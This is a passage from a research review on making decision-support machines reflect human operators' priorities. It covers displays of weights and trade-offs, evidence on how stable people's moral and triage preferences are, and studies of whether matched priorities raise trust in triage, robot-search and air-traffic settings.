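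Chen and colleagues describe similar designs by Kilgore and Voshell for uncrewed vehicles. Vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and those with equipment better suited to the task have more solid ones. An operator can then see at a glance why the machine did not choose the nearest vehicle. A grid of blocks represents the fuel supply, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would use too much fuel, some of its blocks fall below the line.

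For the two-vehicle example, a designer could plot time against discoverability, with A at a time of 20 and a discoverability of 70, and B at 50 and 20. A line at the officer's discoverability limit of 60 would show that A exceeds it, whatever weights the machine used. But the plot would not explain why the machine chose A. It would also reproduce any error in the scores and leave out anything the work analysis had missed, such as the privacy of people along the route.

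The designer could show the machine's priorities by drawing a line through A that joins all the combinations the machine rates as equally good. If fuel use is the same, weights of 80/10/10 make this line very steep, and it reaches zero discoverability at a time score of 28.75. The machine would therefore rate A above a perfectly hidden vehicle that was only nine points slower.

### The vehicle-management screen

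The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues shows how much of this information fits on one screen. For each mission, participants saw a map with a search area, two vehicles and their routes. The machine recommended one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B, and participants had up to 25 seconds to choose. They completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one.

One window showed the percentage weights that the researchers had set for travel time, discoverability and fuel in each mission. Sometimes one objective dominated (80/10/10), and sometimes two had equal weight (45/45/10). The map also had four symbols for conditions such as rain, each showing which score the condition affected, in which direction and by how much. Only conditions on a vehicle's route counted, and each mission had one to three of these. Another window listed the conditions and their effects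 in words.

Both displays included a table with one row for each objective, and the rows were taller for objectives the machine weighted more heavily. The fuller display also labelled one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" in each row, and it added three bar graphs of the machine's scores. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the machine had factored in and the points it had added or subtracted for them. A green border marked the vehicle the machine rated better on that objective.

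| Part of the screen | Display | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as percentages | Both | A priority error, if the operator disagrees with the weights set for the mission |
| Row heights | Both | A priority error, if the machine has misread those weights |
| Conditions on the map and in the list | Both | A factual error, if the operator checks them against the machine's scores |
| "Better" and "poorer" labels | Fuller | A factual error that puts the wrong vehicle ahead on an objective |
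| Symbols above the bars | Fuller | A factual error, if the machine missed a condition |
| Points added or subtracted, and final scores | Fuller | A factual error, if the machine miscalculated an effect |

Suppose the machine misses a flood that adds 30 points to A's travel time. With the basic display, the participant has to find the flood symbol on A's route, adjust A's score and redo the comparison without seeing the machine's calculation. The fuller display shows A's time bar at 20 with no flood symbol above it. A participant who notices this can work out that A's time score should be 50, the same as B's, and that B is better on the other two objectives.

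In a tenth of the missions where the advice was correct, the researchers included errors that did not change which vehicle was best, so finding a mistake was not enough reason to reject the advice.

The screen is much better at exposing factual errors than priority errors. An operator who compared the rows with the percentages would notice if the machine had misread its instructions, but row height is a crude measure. In the two-vehicle example, raising the weight on time from 45 to 55 per cent, with the remaining weight shared equally, changes the advice from B to A. If height is proportional to weight, the time row would grow by only 22 per cent. The percentages are precise, but an operator can't tell from them who set them or why.

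The weights were never wrong in the experiment. All the bad advice came from conditions that the machine had missed or miscalculated, so the results cannot show whether people would notice an error in the weights.

### What a display of priorities needs

None of these accounts fully specifies how to let an operator inspect a machine's priorities. The table lists what a display would need to make this possible. The right-hand column gives the closest published requirement, and the examples go beyond what has been published.

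| What the operator needs | Example | Closest published requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in use and their source | Time 80, discoverability 10, fuel 10, set by headquarters this morning | The robot's priorities among general kinds of behaviour (Lyons) |
| The losing option and what it would have gained | B is 30 points slower, but 50 points better on discoverability and 10 on fuel | Trade-offs between alternatives (Chen and colleagues) |
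| The change in weights that would reverse the advice | B wins if the weight on time falls below 50 | Comparison of solutions in a "what if" mode (Chen and colleagues) |
| The machine's uncertainty | The officer's weight on time is probably between 60 and 90 | Uncertainty about predicted outcomes (Chen and colleagues) |
| A control for correcting the weights | A slider that updates the advice before the officer commits to it | Directability (Johnson and colleagues) |

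The MITRE guide covers the last item more directly, since it requires that operators can set and change the machine's priorities. The other inferences follow from how priority errors arise, but they need testing with operators.

Knowing where a weight came from helps the officer decide whether to overrule it. A weight of 80 from this morning's orders deserves more deference than one the machine has inferred from three accepted recommendations. The display should also list any firm limits, such as the maximum discoverability the officer will accept.

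Working out what would reverse the advice is harder than it looks, because taking weight from one objective means giving it to another. Starting from 80/10/10, the vehicles tie at three different points, depending on where the weight goes:

- If discoverability and fuel share it equally, they tie at 50/25/25.
- If discoverability gets all of it, they tie at 57.5/32.5/10.
- If fuel gets all of it, they tie at 35/10/55.

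An officer worried about concealment needs the second figure, because shifting 22.5 points of weight from time to discoverability is enough for B to win. A display that gave only the first figure would make the advice look safer than it is, by suggesting that the weight on time could fall by 30 points before B won.

Uncertainty about the weights is different from uncertainty about the facts. In the searcher example, the robot's average health weight of 0.7 came from two equally likely values, 0.9 and 0.5, and a display of the average alone would have hidden this. The spread matters most when it crosses a tipping point. If the officer's weight on time lies between 60 and 90, with the rest shared equally, A is the best option across the whole range. A range of 40 to 70 does cross a tipping point, so the machine should ask the officer.

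A single confidence figure cannot show whether the machine's priorities match the operator's. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, half of the participants also saw whether the machine was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. Those figures were the chance that the advice was correct under the weights set for the mission, so an operator with different priorities could receive highly confident advice to send the wrong vehicle.

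The control should make clear how long a correction lasts. An officer who lowers the weight on time because of one exposed road may not want the machine to treat every later mission the same way. If the machine also learns from behaviour, then before updating its estimate of the officer's priorities, it could prompt the officer to confirm whether the change applies only to this mission.

### Evidence without a recommendation

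A more radical proposal is to remove the advice. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

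Miller argues that most decision aids resemble Bluster. Their recommendations encourage people to fixate on one option, and their explanations mainly defend that option. Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI", in which the machine may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to explore and the machine supplies evidence for and against them. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If a doctor then chooses to examine basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

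Part of the case for this design comes from research on how experts decide. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A machine that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does little to help with that search.

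*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) puts the proposal into practice with a measure called weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between a finding's probability if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, bleeding occurs in 40 per cent of carcinomas and 10 per cent of other lesions. The ratio is 4, so bleeding counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits in favour of carcinoma. Itching occurs in 15 per cent of carcinomas and 30 per cent of other lesions, so it counts as 1 bit against. If the two findings are independent, they add up to 1 bit in favour, which doubles the odds of carcinoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that produces this kind of evidence from images, and demonstrates the tool on skin cancer.

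In Le and colleagues' experiments, people given evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than people given recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to rely on it too little.

Unlike a diagnosis, which is a question of fact, the choice of vehicle also depends on priorities. The machine could list A's advantage on time and its disadvantages on the other two objectives without weights, but the officer would still have to decide whether the advantage outweighed the disadvantages. Miller credits evaluative AI with helping people to compare trade-offs but acknowledges that it does not help determine what stakeholders value.

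The machine's priorities can also affect the decision when it narrows down the options. If there are 20 vehicles and it shows the three with the best weighted totals, the officer may never see the one ranked fourth under headquarters' weights. A safer filter would remove only vehicles that are worse than some other vehicle on every objective, since no set of weights could make them the best choice. This could leave a long list, because a vehicle that is excellent on one objective can stay on it however bad it is on the rest.

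### The cost in time and attention

The main objection to all these displays is that operators have to read them. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, although the machine can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator. Lyons warns that too much information may confuse and frustrate people. Miller doubts that evaluative AI will reduce mental effort and expects people to like it less than recommendations. Evaluative AI is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore the options. It might suit a surgeon planning the next day's operation, but probably not an officer with 25 seconds to decide.

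The objection is not decisive, because participants in the vehicle task decided faster with the fuller display and found the work less demanding. But they had no other task to do at the same time. Designers also cannot assume that the extra reading helps, because Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

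Designers can save the officer time by separating checks of road conditions from checks of the weights. Road conditions may change during a mission, so the officer has to check them then. Weights usually change less often, so the officer could review them beforehand, as in a confirmation briefing. During the mission, the display could show a short summary when no plausible change in weights would alter the advice, and the full comparison when a small change would. It should also alert the officer if anyone changes the weights. However, an officer who approved the weights at the briefing might not think to question them when the fog lifts.

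The wording of a display can influence an officer's priorities even when the officer has more time. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people took more risks when the same choice was worded to emphasise losses instead of gains, and they recommend that military displays give the chance of success. An officer who reads that A has a 70 per cent chance of arriving unseen might therefore set the slider differently from one who reads that it has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered.

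## Are people's priorities stable enough to measure?

If rewording a forecast can move the officer's slider, the officer may not have had a firm weight in mind before looking at the screen. This is a problem for swing weighting, triage probes and learning from refusals, which all assume that people bring priorities to a task and that a good method will recover them with some error. Many psychologists who study decisions think that people often construct their preferences while answering, partly from the question itself. If so, a different method would have produced different weights, and neither set would be the true one.

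### Answers that depend on the question

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. One bet gave a high chance of a modest win, and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each bet separately. Someone with a single fixed ranking of the two bets would not do both. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the amount they could win when setting a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

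A designer could run into this by asking the officer how many minutes of delay they would accept in exchange for concealment. Because the officer has to answer in minutes, they may give time more weight than they would when choosing between two vehicles.

Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people also adjust their weights too little when the range of an objective changes. In the two-vehicle example, halving the time scale should have cut the points for time from 100 to 50. An officer who cut them only to 75 would get vehicle A instead of B, because the two vehicles tie when time has about 67 points and A wins above that.

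The third kind of evidence comes from framing. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 per cent of a second group preferred the certain option when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths. Triage researchers try to measure risk aversion, among other attributes, and the same medic might appear risk-averse when asked about lives saved but risk-seeking when asked about deaths.

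These experiments show that the way a question is asked can affect the answer, but the experimenters chose options that were hard to choose between. The bets were worth about the same, and both disease programmes would save 200 people on average. People might still have firm priorities when the difference between the options is larger.

### The same patients, over and over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating easy and hard choices. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, they answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged to make the repeats harder to spot. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

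In one of the hard cases, Patient A would gain more years of life than Patient B (25 versus 20) and had more elderly dependants (two versus one). Patient B could work more hours a week after the operation (30 versus 10) and had waited longer (seven years versus five). About 63 per cent of the answers favoured A.

Boerstler and colleagues scored a person's stability on each case as the share of times they chose the patient they chose more often. Scores averaged at least 99 per cent for the three easy cases and 86 to 88 per cent for the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in each of the six cases. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, so 86 per cent is less stable than it sounds. A person with that score whose answers vary at random would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

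Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that answers to the hard cases were least stable when the patients' weighted totals were nearly equal. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. When a pop-up asked them to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

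Unfortunately, close calls are also the most informative questions. If one vehicle is better on every objective, the officer's choice provides no information about the weights. Programs that choose their questions adaptively tend to ask about close calls, and *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers who use such programs need to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary. Suppose a program asks five close questions, and each answer has a 14 per cent chance of differing from the one the person usually gives. The chance that all five are typical is 0.86⁵, or 47 per cent, so a program that treats every answer as certain would more likely than not be relying on at least one atypical answer.

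Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers. They then checked how often two of these models would choose the same patient across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they did the same with a simulated chooser that followed one fixed set of rules.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
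| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of the simulated chooser | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated chooser falls short of 100 per cent because 60 answers are not enough to reconstruct its rules exactly. So in the second study, a little over half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from the modelling, and the rest, about nine percentage points, from the person.

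People agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers. A gap this small would weaken the case for personal profiles, but the real gap is probably wider. The comparison between strangers used models built from all of each person's sessions, and more data reduces noise and raises agreement.

The participants were members of the public with no stake in the outcome. A transplant surgeon who makes such choices every month might have firmer views, or might see more reasons on each side and waver just as much.

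### Changed behaviour and unchanged priorities

Cohn and colleagues, who study triage in DARPA's programme, assume the opposite. They treat decision-maker attributes as stable traits and argue that behaviour can change while the priority behind it stays the same. For example, a medic who cares most about saving lives might begin with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical cases once enough of the first group are safe. Someone who recorded only the type of patient treated would think the medic had changed priorities.

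The argument is right in principle, because an officer whose weights never change will still send A on one mission and B on the next if the road floods. But it cannot explain the kidney results, since the patients were identical each time. It also makes stability hard to disprove, because after the fact one can nearly always find an unchanged priority that fits the behaviour. A proper test would be to predict when a medic with this priority should switch to the critical cases, and then check whether such medics do.

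The better evidence for stability is that people were almost perfectly consistent in the easy kidney cases, so they were not inventing their priorities from nothing each time. They seem to know roughly what matters to them, but not precisely enough to settle every close call. This rough knowledge would be enough to distinguish a medic who nearly always puts numbers first from one who hardly ever does. It may not be enough to distinguish a medic with a target of 60 from one with a target of 50, although a machine that picks the closest option could treat those two medics in opposite ways.

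### Building the triage measures

Cohn and colleagues' development studies show how much of the apparent instability in people's priorities can come from the measure. Their first study collected 28 probe responses from ten people, an average of fewer than three each, on willingness to withhold care, concern for quality of life and concern for the mission. It grouped individual responses rather than people, so the clusters could not show whether any one person answered consistently.

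Using distributions instead of single numbers as targets widened the spread of alignment scores, but a distribution shows how much a medic's answers varied, not why. A distribution with two peaks might come from a medic who has good reason to treat two kinds of case differently, or from one who can't decide. A machine matched to the indecisive medic would copy the indecision.

A trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics also used too few probes, only about 12 for each attribute. Suppose a medic would choose the option that saves more lives in 70 per cent of all possible probes. With 12 probes, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/12), or about 26 percentage points, so the measured figure could easily fall between 44 and 96 per cent. With 40 probes, which is within the range the team thought necessary, the margin is about 14 points. Two tests of 12 probes could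 therefore produce very different profiles of someone whose priorities had not changed.

Participants in that trial also found many scenarios too unclear to apply their usual strategy with confidence. For the following study, the team cut each scenario to six probes and added the injury-severity estimates that make the trade-off plainer. This probably gives clearer answers, but it shows what medics put first when someone has pointed out the trade-off, which nobody will do on a battlefield.

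Quality of life was harder to measure than lives saved. In the third study, how closely a machine matched a participant on lives saved predicted trust, but how closely it matched them on quality of life did so only after the team rescored the answers using population calibration. One possible reason is that injury severity bears directly on survival, whereas to judge quality of life, medics had to imagine how well a patient would be living years later. The rescored result suggests that the problem was with the original scoring rather than the medics. However, the team developed the new scoring after the original scores had failed to predict trust, so testing it on new participants would provide stronger evidence.

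Errors of this kind matter because a small change in the target can change which machine looks best. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* used one physician's triage choices as the target for three language models. Changing the target so that patients with eye pain always came first shifted the ranking of the models considerably.

### From text probes to virtual reality

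To be useful, a profile should predict a medic's behaviour as well as their answers to more text probes. McVay and colleagues therefore compared medics' scores with their behaviour in a virtual-reality scene that gave them more freedom to act. They report that the scores predicted how medics tagged casualties, the order in which they treated them and whom they evacuated. They also found effects involving proximity and a threat introduced during the scene.

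This is the most direct evidence that the probes measure something beyond test-taking, but McVay and colleagues give no effect sizes. Prediction can mean a correlation of 0.2, which accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour, or one of 0.7, which accounts for 49 per cent. A surgeon deciding whether to hand over a triage station would want to know how strong the correlation was. The British trial also used virtual reality, but Dstl had not published its results when it described the trial in March 2026.

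Even a large effect would show only that priorities carry over from a questionnaire to a more realistic task, not that they last for months. Cohn and colleagues leave tracking profiles over time to future work.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. They call the result test-retest reliability. Boerstler and colleagues point out that most surveys of preferences for AI systems ask people only once.

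In the simplest theory, each score is the sum of a settled priority and a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the priority. Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between a priority and behaviour is 0.5 and the probes have a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √0.6, or 0.39. A weak correlation between medics' answers to text probes and their behaviour in virtual reality might therefore mean that they act against their stated priorities, or that they answered too few probes.

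Neither low reliability nor the stability score from the kidney studies shows whether people were inconsistent or had changed their minds. Someone who picks Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five has probably changed their mind, and someone who alternates between the two is probably undecided, but both score 50 per cent.

To distinguish noise from real change, researchers can look at the order of the answers and compare repeats a few minutes apart with repeats several weeks apart. If a medic reverses 15 per cent of answers within a session and 15 per cent a month later, noise is enough to explain both figures. If the later figure is 35 per cent, something has probably changed. A weakness of the short gap is that people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

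*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of repeat in a larger kidney study, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Models of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12. This suggests that, at least over two weeks, people's priorities drift slightly and their answers contain a lot of noise.

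People differed widely around the average. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures, how often they changed their answers and how much the models of their sessions disagreed. The steady group was the 147 people in the steadier half on both measures, and the unsteady group was the 153 in the less steady half on both. Personal models trained on part of someone's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. In three out of four comparisons, the models' predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as people answered more questions.

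The steady group also changed, relying on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they don't record the reason for a change. Researchers would have to ask participants why their choices changed.

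A medic who answers probes at a desk may have different priorities under fire, so researchers need to test the effect of stress separately. Brunyé and Giles, who work at a US Army research centre, have developed a virtual-reality military scenario in which the threat of a shock produces measurable stress responses. Researchers could test each medic twice when calm and twice under stress, in varying order. If the two calm profiles match and so do the two stressed ones, but the calm and stressed profiles differ, the medic has two stable sets of priorities. Someone would then have to decide which set the machine should use, and the medic, once calm, seems the right person to ask.

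### What a designer can do now

Until such tests exist, a designer can at least repeat the hardest questions on another day and in another format, and keep the range of answers instead of a single number. Often the range won't change the recommendation. If the officer gives discoverability 75 points one week and 60 the next, the machine recommends B both times, because B scores higher whenever discoverability gets more than 55. If the second answer is 50, the recommendation depends on the day the designer asked, so the machine should show both vehicles and leave the choice to the officer.

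The designer should also show the officer any conflicting answers and ask which one to keep, and why. The designer seldom knows whether the answers differ because of random noise, which would justify averaging them, or a real change of mind, which would justify using the latest. The designer has reason to update the weight if the officer explains that a vehicle was lost last week, or to ask again if the officer is surprised by the difference.

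How much instability is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that 80 to 90 per cent stability may be good enough for some purposes, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. They also note that people can change their answers without being inconsistent, since someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either. The choice still matters to the patients, so a hospital could agree in advance on a tie-breaking rule, such as giving priority to whoever has waited longest. The outcome would then not depend on the mood of the person whose profile the machine uses.

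## Does sharing an operator's priorities earn trust, and is the trust deserved?

Designers usually justify profiling operators by saying that people will trust a machine that shares their priorities. A surgeon who hands over a triage station to such a machine benefits if it also assesses the casualties' injuries correctly. If it does not, the surgeon's trust makes matters worse, because nobody is checking its assessments. Most experiments have tested whether people trust a machine that shares their priorities, and few have tested whether that trust is deserved.

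### Triage machines that decide as the medic would

In the trust experiments for DARPA's programme, Cohn and colleagues used probes to measure each participant's priorities, then showed participants triage decisions by anonymous decision-makers. Participants saw no explanations and did not know whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. After each set, they rated how much they trusted the decision-maker and how willing they were to delegate similar decisions to it. Hiding the source kept participants' general feelings about AI from affecting the ratings.

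In the trial with 32 medical staff, the match between a decision-maker's priorities and a participant's did not significantly predict trust. This was true both for saving the most lives and for survivors' quality of life. The result is weak evidence against a link, because the trial used too few probes and the machines had trained on too narrow a range of situations.

The next study used plainer scenarios and also showed participants the options each decision-maker had turned down. The adjusted machines behaved less like the unadjusted baseline than before. This time, a closer match on saving lives predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but a closer match on quality of life did not reliably predict either.

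The match on both attributes predicted trust and delegation only after the team rescored the answers using population calibration. The team reanalysed the same data rather than running a third experiment, so a link had a second opportunity to appear by chance. If no link exists and each analysis has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive across the two is up to 10 per cent.

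*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (October 2025), a journal article on medical triage, states the same conclusion in its title. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested a simpler version of this claim on 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made a triage choice, then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. For example, both cases might involve a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the injuries would differ.

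Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If 40 per cent of people would trust a decision-maker who disagreed with them, this ratio implies that about 55 per cent would trust one who agreed. Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the decision-maker's reasons. They conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but their statistical model does not support this. Neither test for an interaction between agreement and explanation was close to significant.

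The strongest triage evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant rated a machine chosen to match their profile closely, one chosen to match it poorly, and an unadjusted baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the machines differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. When participants had to delegate to either the matched machine or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time, which was DARPA's target for the programme's second phase.

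A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust, despite the 85 per cent preference for the matched machine. One explanation is that people differ greatly in how much they trust anything. A generous medic might give the matched machine 5 out of 5 and the baseline 4, while a sceptical one gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the matched machine, but the gap between the medics is three times the gap between the machines. Designers can use the 85 per cent figure to predict which machine medics will choose, but alignment is a poor predictor of whether a particular medic will trust a machine at all.

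The 85 per cent might also include some preference for adjusted machines in general. Medics were more likely to prefer the matched machine when it matched them more closely, which suggests that personal fit mattered. A cleaner test would offer each medic a choice between a machine matched to them and one matched to a colleague.

### Two experiments with the armoured robot

The triage participants judged decisions without experiencing the results. In Bhat and Shi's town search, students chose whether to follow a robot's advice and then found out whether a gunman was waiting. Each student completed three 40-site missions, each with a different robot. One robot assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another estimated the student's priorities to predict their behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third adopted the student's estimated priorities and based its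 advice on them.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robots started with a good estimate of people's priorities, based on data from earlier participants at the same university. In the second, with 24 students, the robots started with no such information.

| Average result | Fixed priorities | Learned but did not adapt | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a good starting estimate** | | | |
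| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Without one** | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
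| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a good estimate of people's priorities, adapting to each individual did not increase trust, and students were significantly less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the robot had little left to adapt to, and that even small changes in its advice may have made it seem less predictable.

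When the robot started without a good estimate of students' priorities, adapting to them raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65. Students also found the adaptive robot less frustrating and thought they had performed better with it. Learning their priorities without acting on them brought almost no improvement, so the benefit came from the change in the robot's advice.

The fixed robot in the first experiment reached an average trust of 0.73 without any personal adjustment, higher than the 0.65 for the adaptive robot in the second. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-chosen default can earn as much trust as a personal profile when operators have similar priorities. The students were young and came from one university, and most cared more about the soldier's health than about time. A single default would work less well for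 experienced surgeons who disagree about triage.

Trust clearly rose in the second experiment, but it is uncertain whether performance improved. Bhat and Shi calculated performance from the health and time remaining at the end of the mission, weighted by the student's stated priorities, so a robot that acted on those priorities should have scored well. The adaptive robot scored 5.7 points higher than the fixed one, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was about a third of the typical spread between students, and an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

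In a companion simulation, Bhat found that mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly when threats were common. When 30 per cent of sites contained a threat, trust often stayed fairly high despite the mismatch, but at 70 per cent it could collapse. An operator who trained with a machine on missions with few threats might therefore come to trust it before its priorities had made much difference to the outcome.

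The later study of 64 medical staff also found a link between alignment and trust, so the link is not limited to students playing a game. However, the medical staff saw no outcomes that they could use to judge the machines.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic control allows a more direct test, because researchers can record a controller's solution to a problem and later offer it back as advice. The problem is usually a conflict, meaning two aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together. A controller can turn either aircraft left or right, at various times and by various amounts. Researchers call the match between a machine's way of solving conflicts and a controller's own "strategic conformance".

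*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment in which 16 professional controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. Controllers accepted these replays more often than advice that differed from their solutions, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them 25 per cent of the time.

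The follow-up study, Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for reasons. One possibility was that controllers distrusted automation, and participants did rate a human source more favourably in questionnaires. Another was that they had changed their minds. Fourteen controllers each solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten followed one broad pattern every time, but only three always picked the same aircraft and turned it right. A machine that copies one of a controller's solutions may therefore suggest something the controller would not choose next time, much as people wavered over the hard kidney cases.

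Matching had only a small effect in this study. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that participants accepted matching solutions more often than non-matching ones. These participants appear to be the nine trainees among the 14 controllers.

The MAHALO project, funded by the European Union, tried to build such advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues worked with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six scenarios. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice on two of the scenarios. One copied the individual's style, another reflected the group's solutions, and the third was optimised to keep the aircraft apart with little detour, regardless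 of controllers' preferences.

| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice | No overall difference |
| Sweden | Controllers agreed more with personal and optimised advice than with group advice | Controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results mostly support this, but in one conflict the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice that copied their own style.

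The personal models may partly explain this result. Six solutions per scenario were too few to train a separate model for each person, so the researchers built the models from any consistent patterns they could find. Most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the two. The optimised advice also differed between countries. It came early in Italy and brought the aircraft within 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles of each other, but came late in Sweden and kept them more than 10 miles apart.

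The researchers split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, with the most detailed display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the advised one typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. The split was exploratory and most of the comparisons were not significant, but most of the significant ones showed the same pattern. The results suggest that a designer might do better to let each controller set a preferred separation than to imitate everything the controller does.

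The team also varied how much the display revealed about the advice, from a single line showing the new heading to a diagram with a written explanation of the target separation. The fuller displays did not increase agreement overall. Controllers who preferred a similar separation generally responded as well or better when they saw more, while the others generally responded worse. Designers should want a display of priorities to have this effect, since it helps people recognise advice that does not suit them.

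None of this shows whether controllers would catch bad advice. In the follow-up study, the researchers told the 14 controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Accepting or rejecting it was therefore mainly a matter of preference.

### Asking people whether a machine shares their values

Researchers can also ask operators how well a machine's priorities match their own. Until recently, most such studies used their own questions, which made the results hard to compare. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues published a tested questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (October 2026). They started with 1,429 questions from earlier studies, had experts judge the most relevant ones, and tested 106 on about 600 people who had watched or read about an AI system at work.

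The final scale has 13 statements. Eight are about whether the system seems to understand the person, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five are about whether its actions and results reflect what the person wants. The scale also has a six-item version, which would be short enough to use between missions.

In a separate group of 225 people, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.60 and 0.64 with a standard measure of trust. People who felt that a system shared their values tended to trust it more, but the correlations were far from perfect. Hegemann and colleagues point out that someone may trust an agent and work well with it even though it pursues outcomes they would reject.

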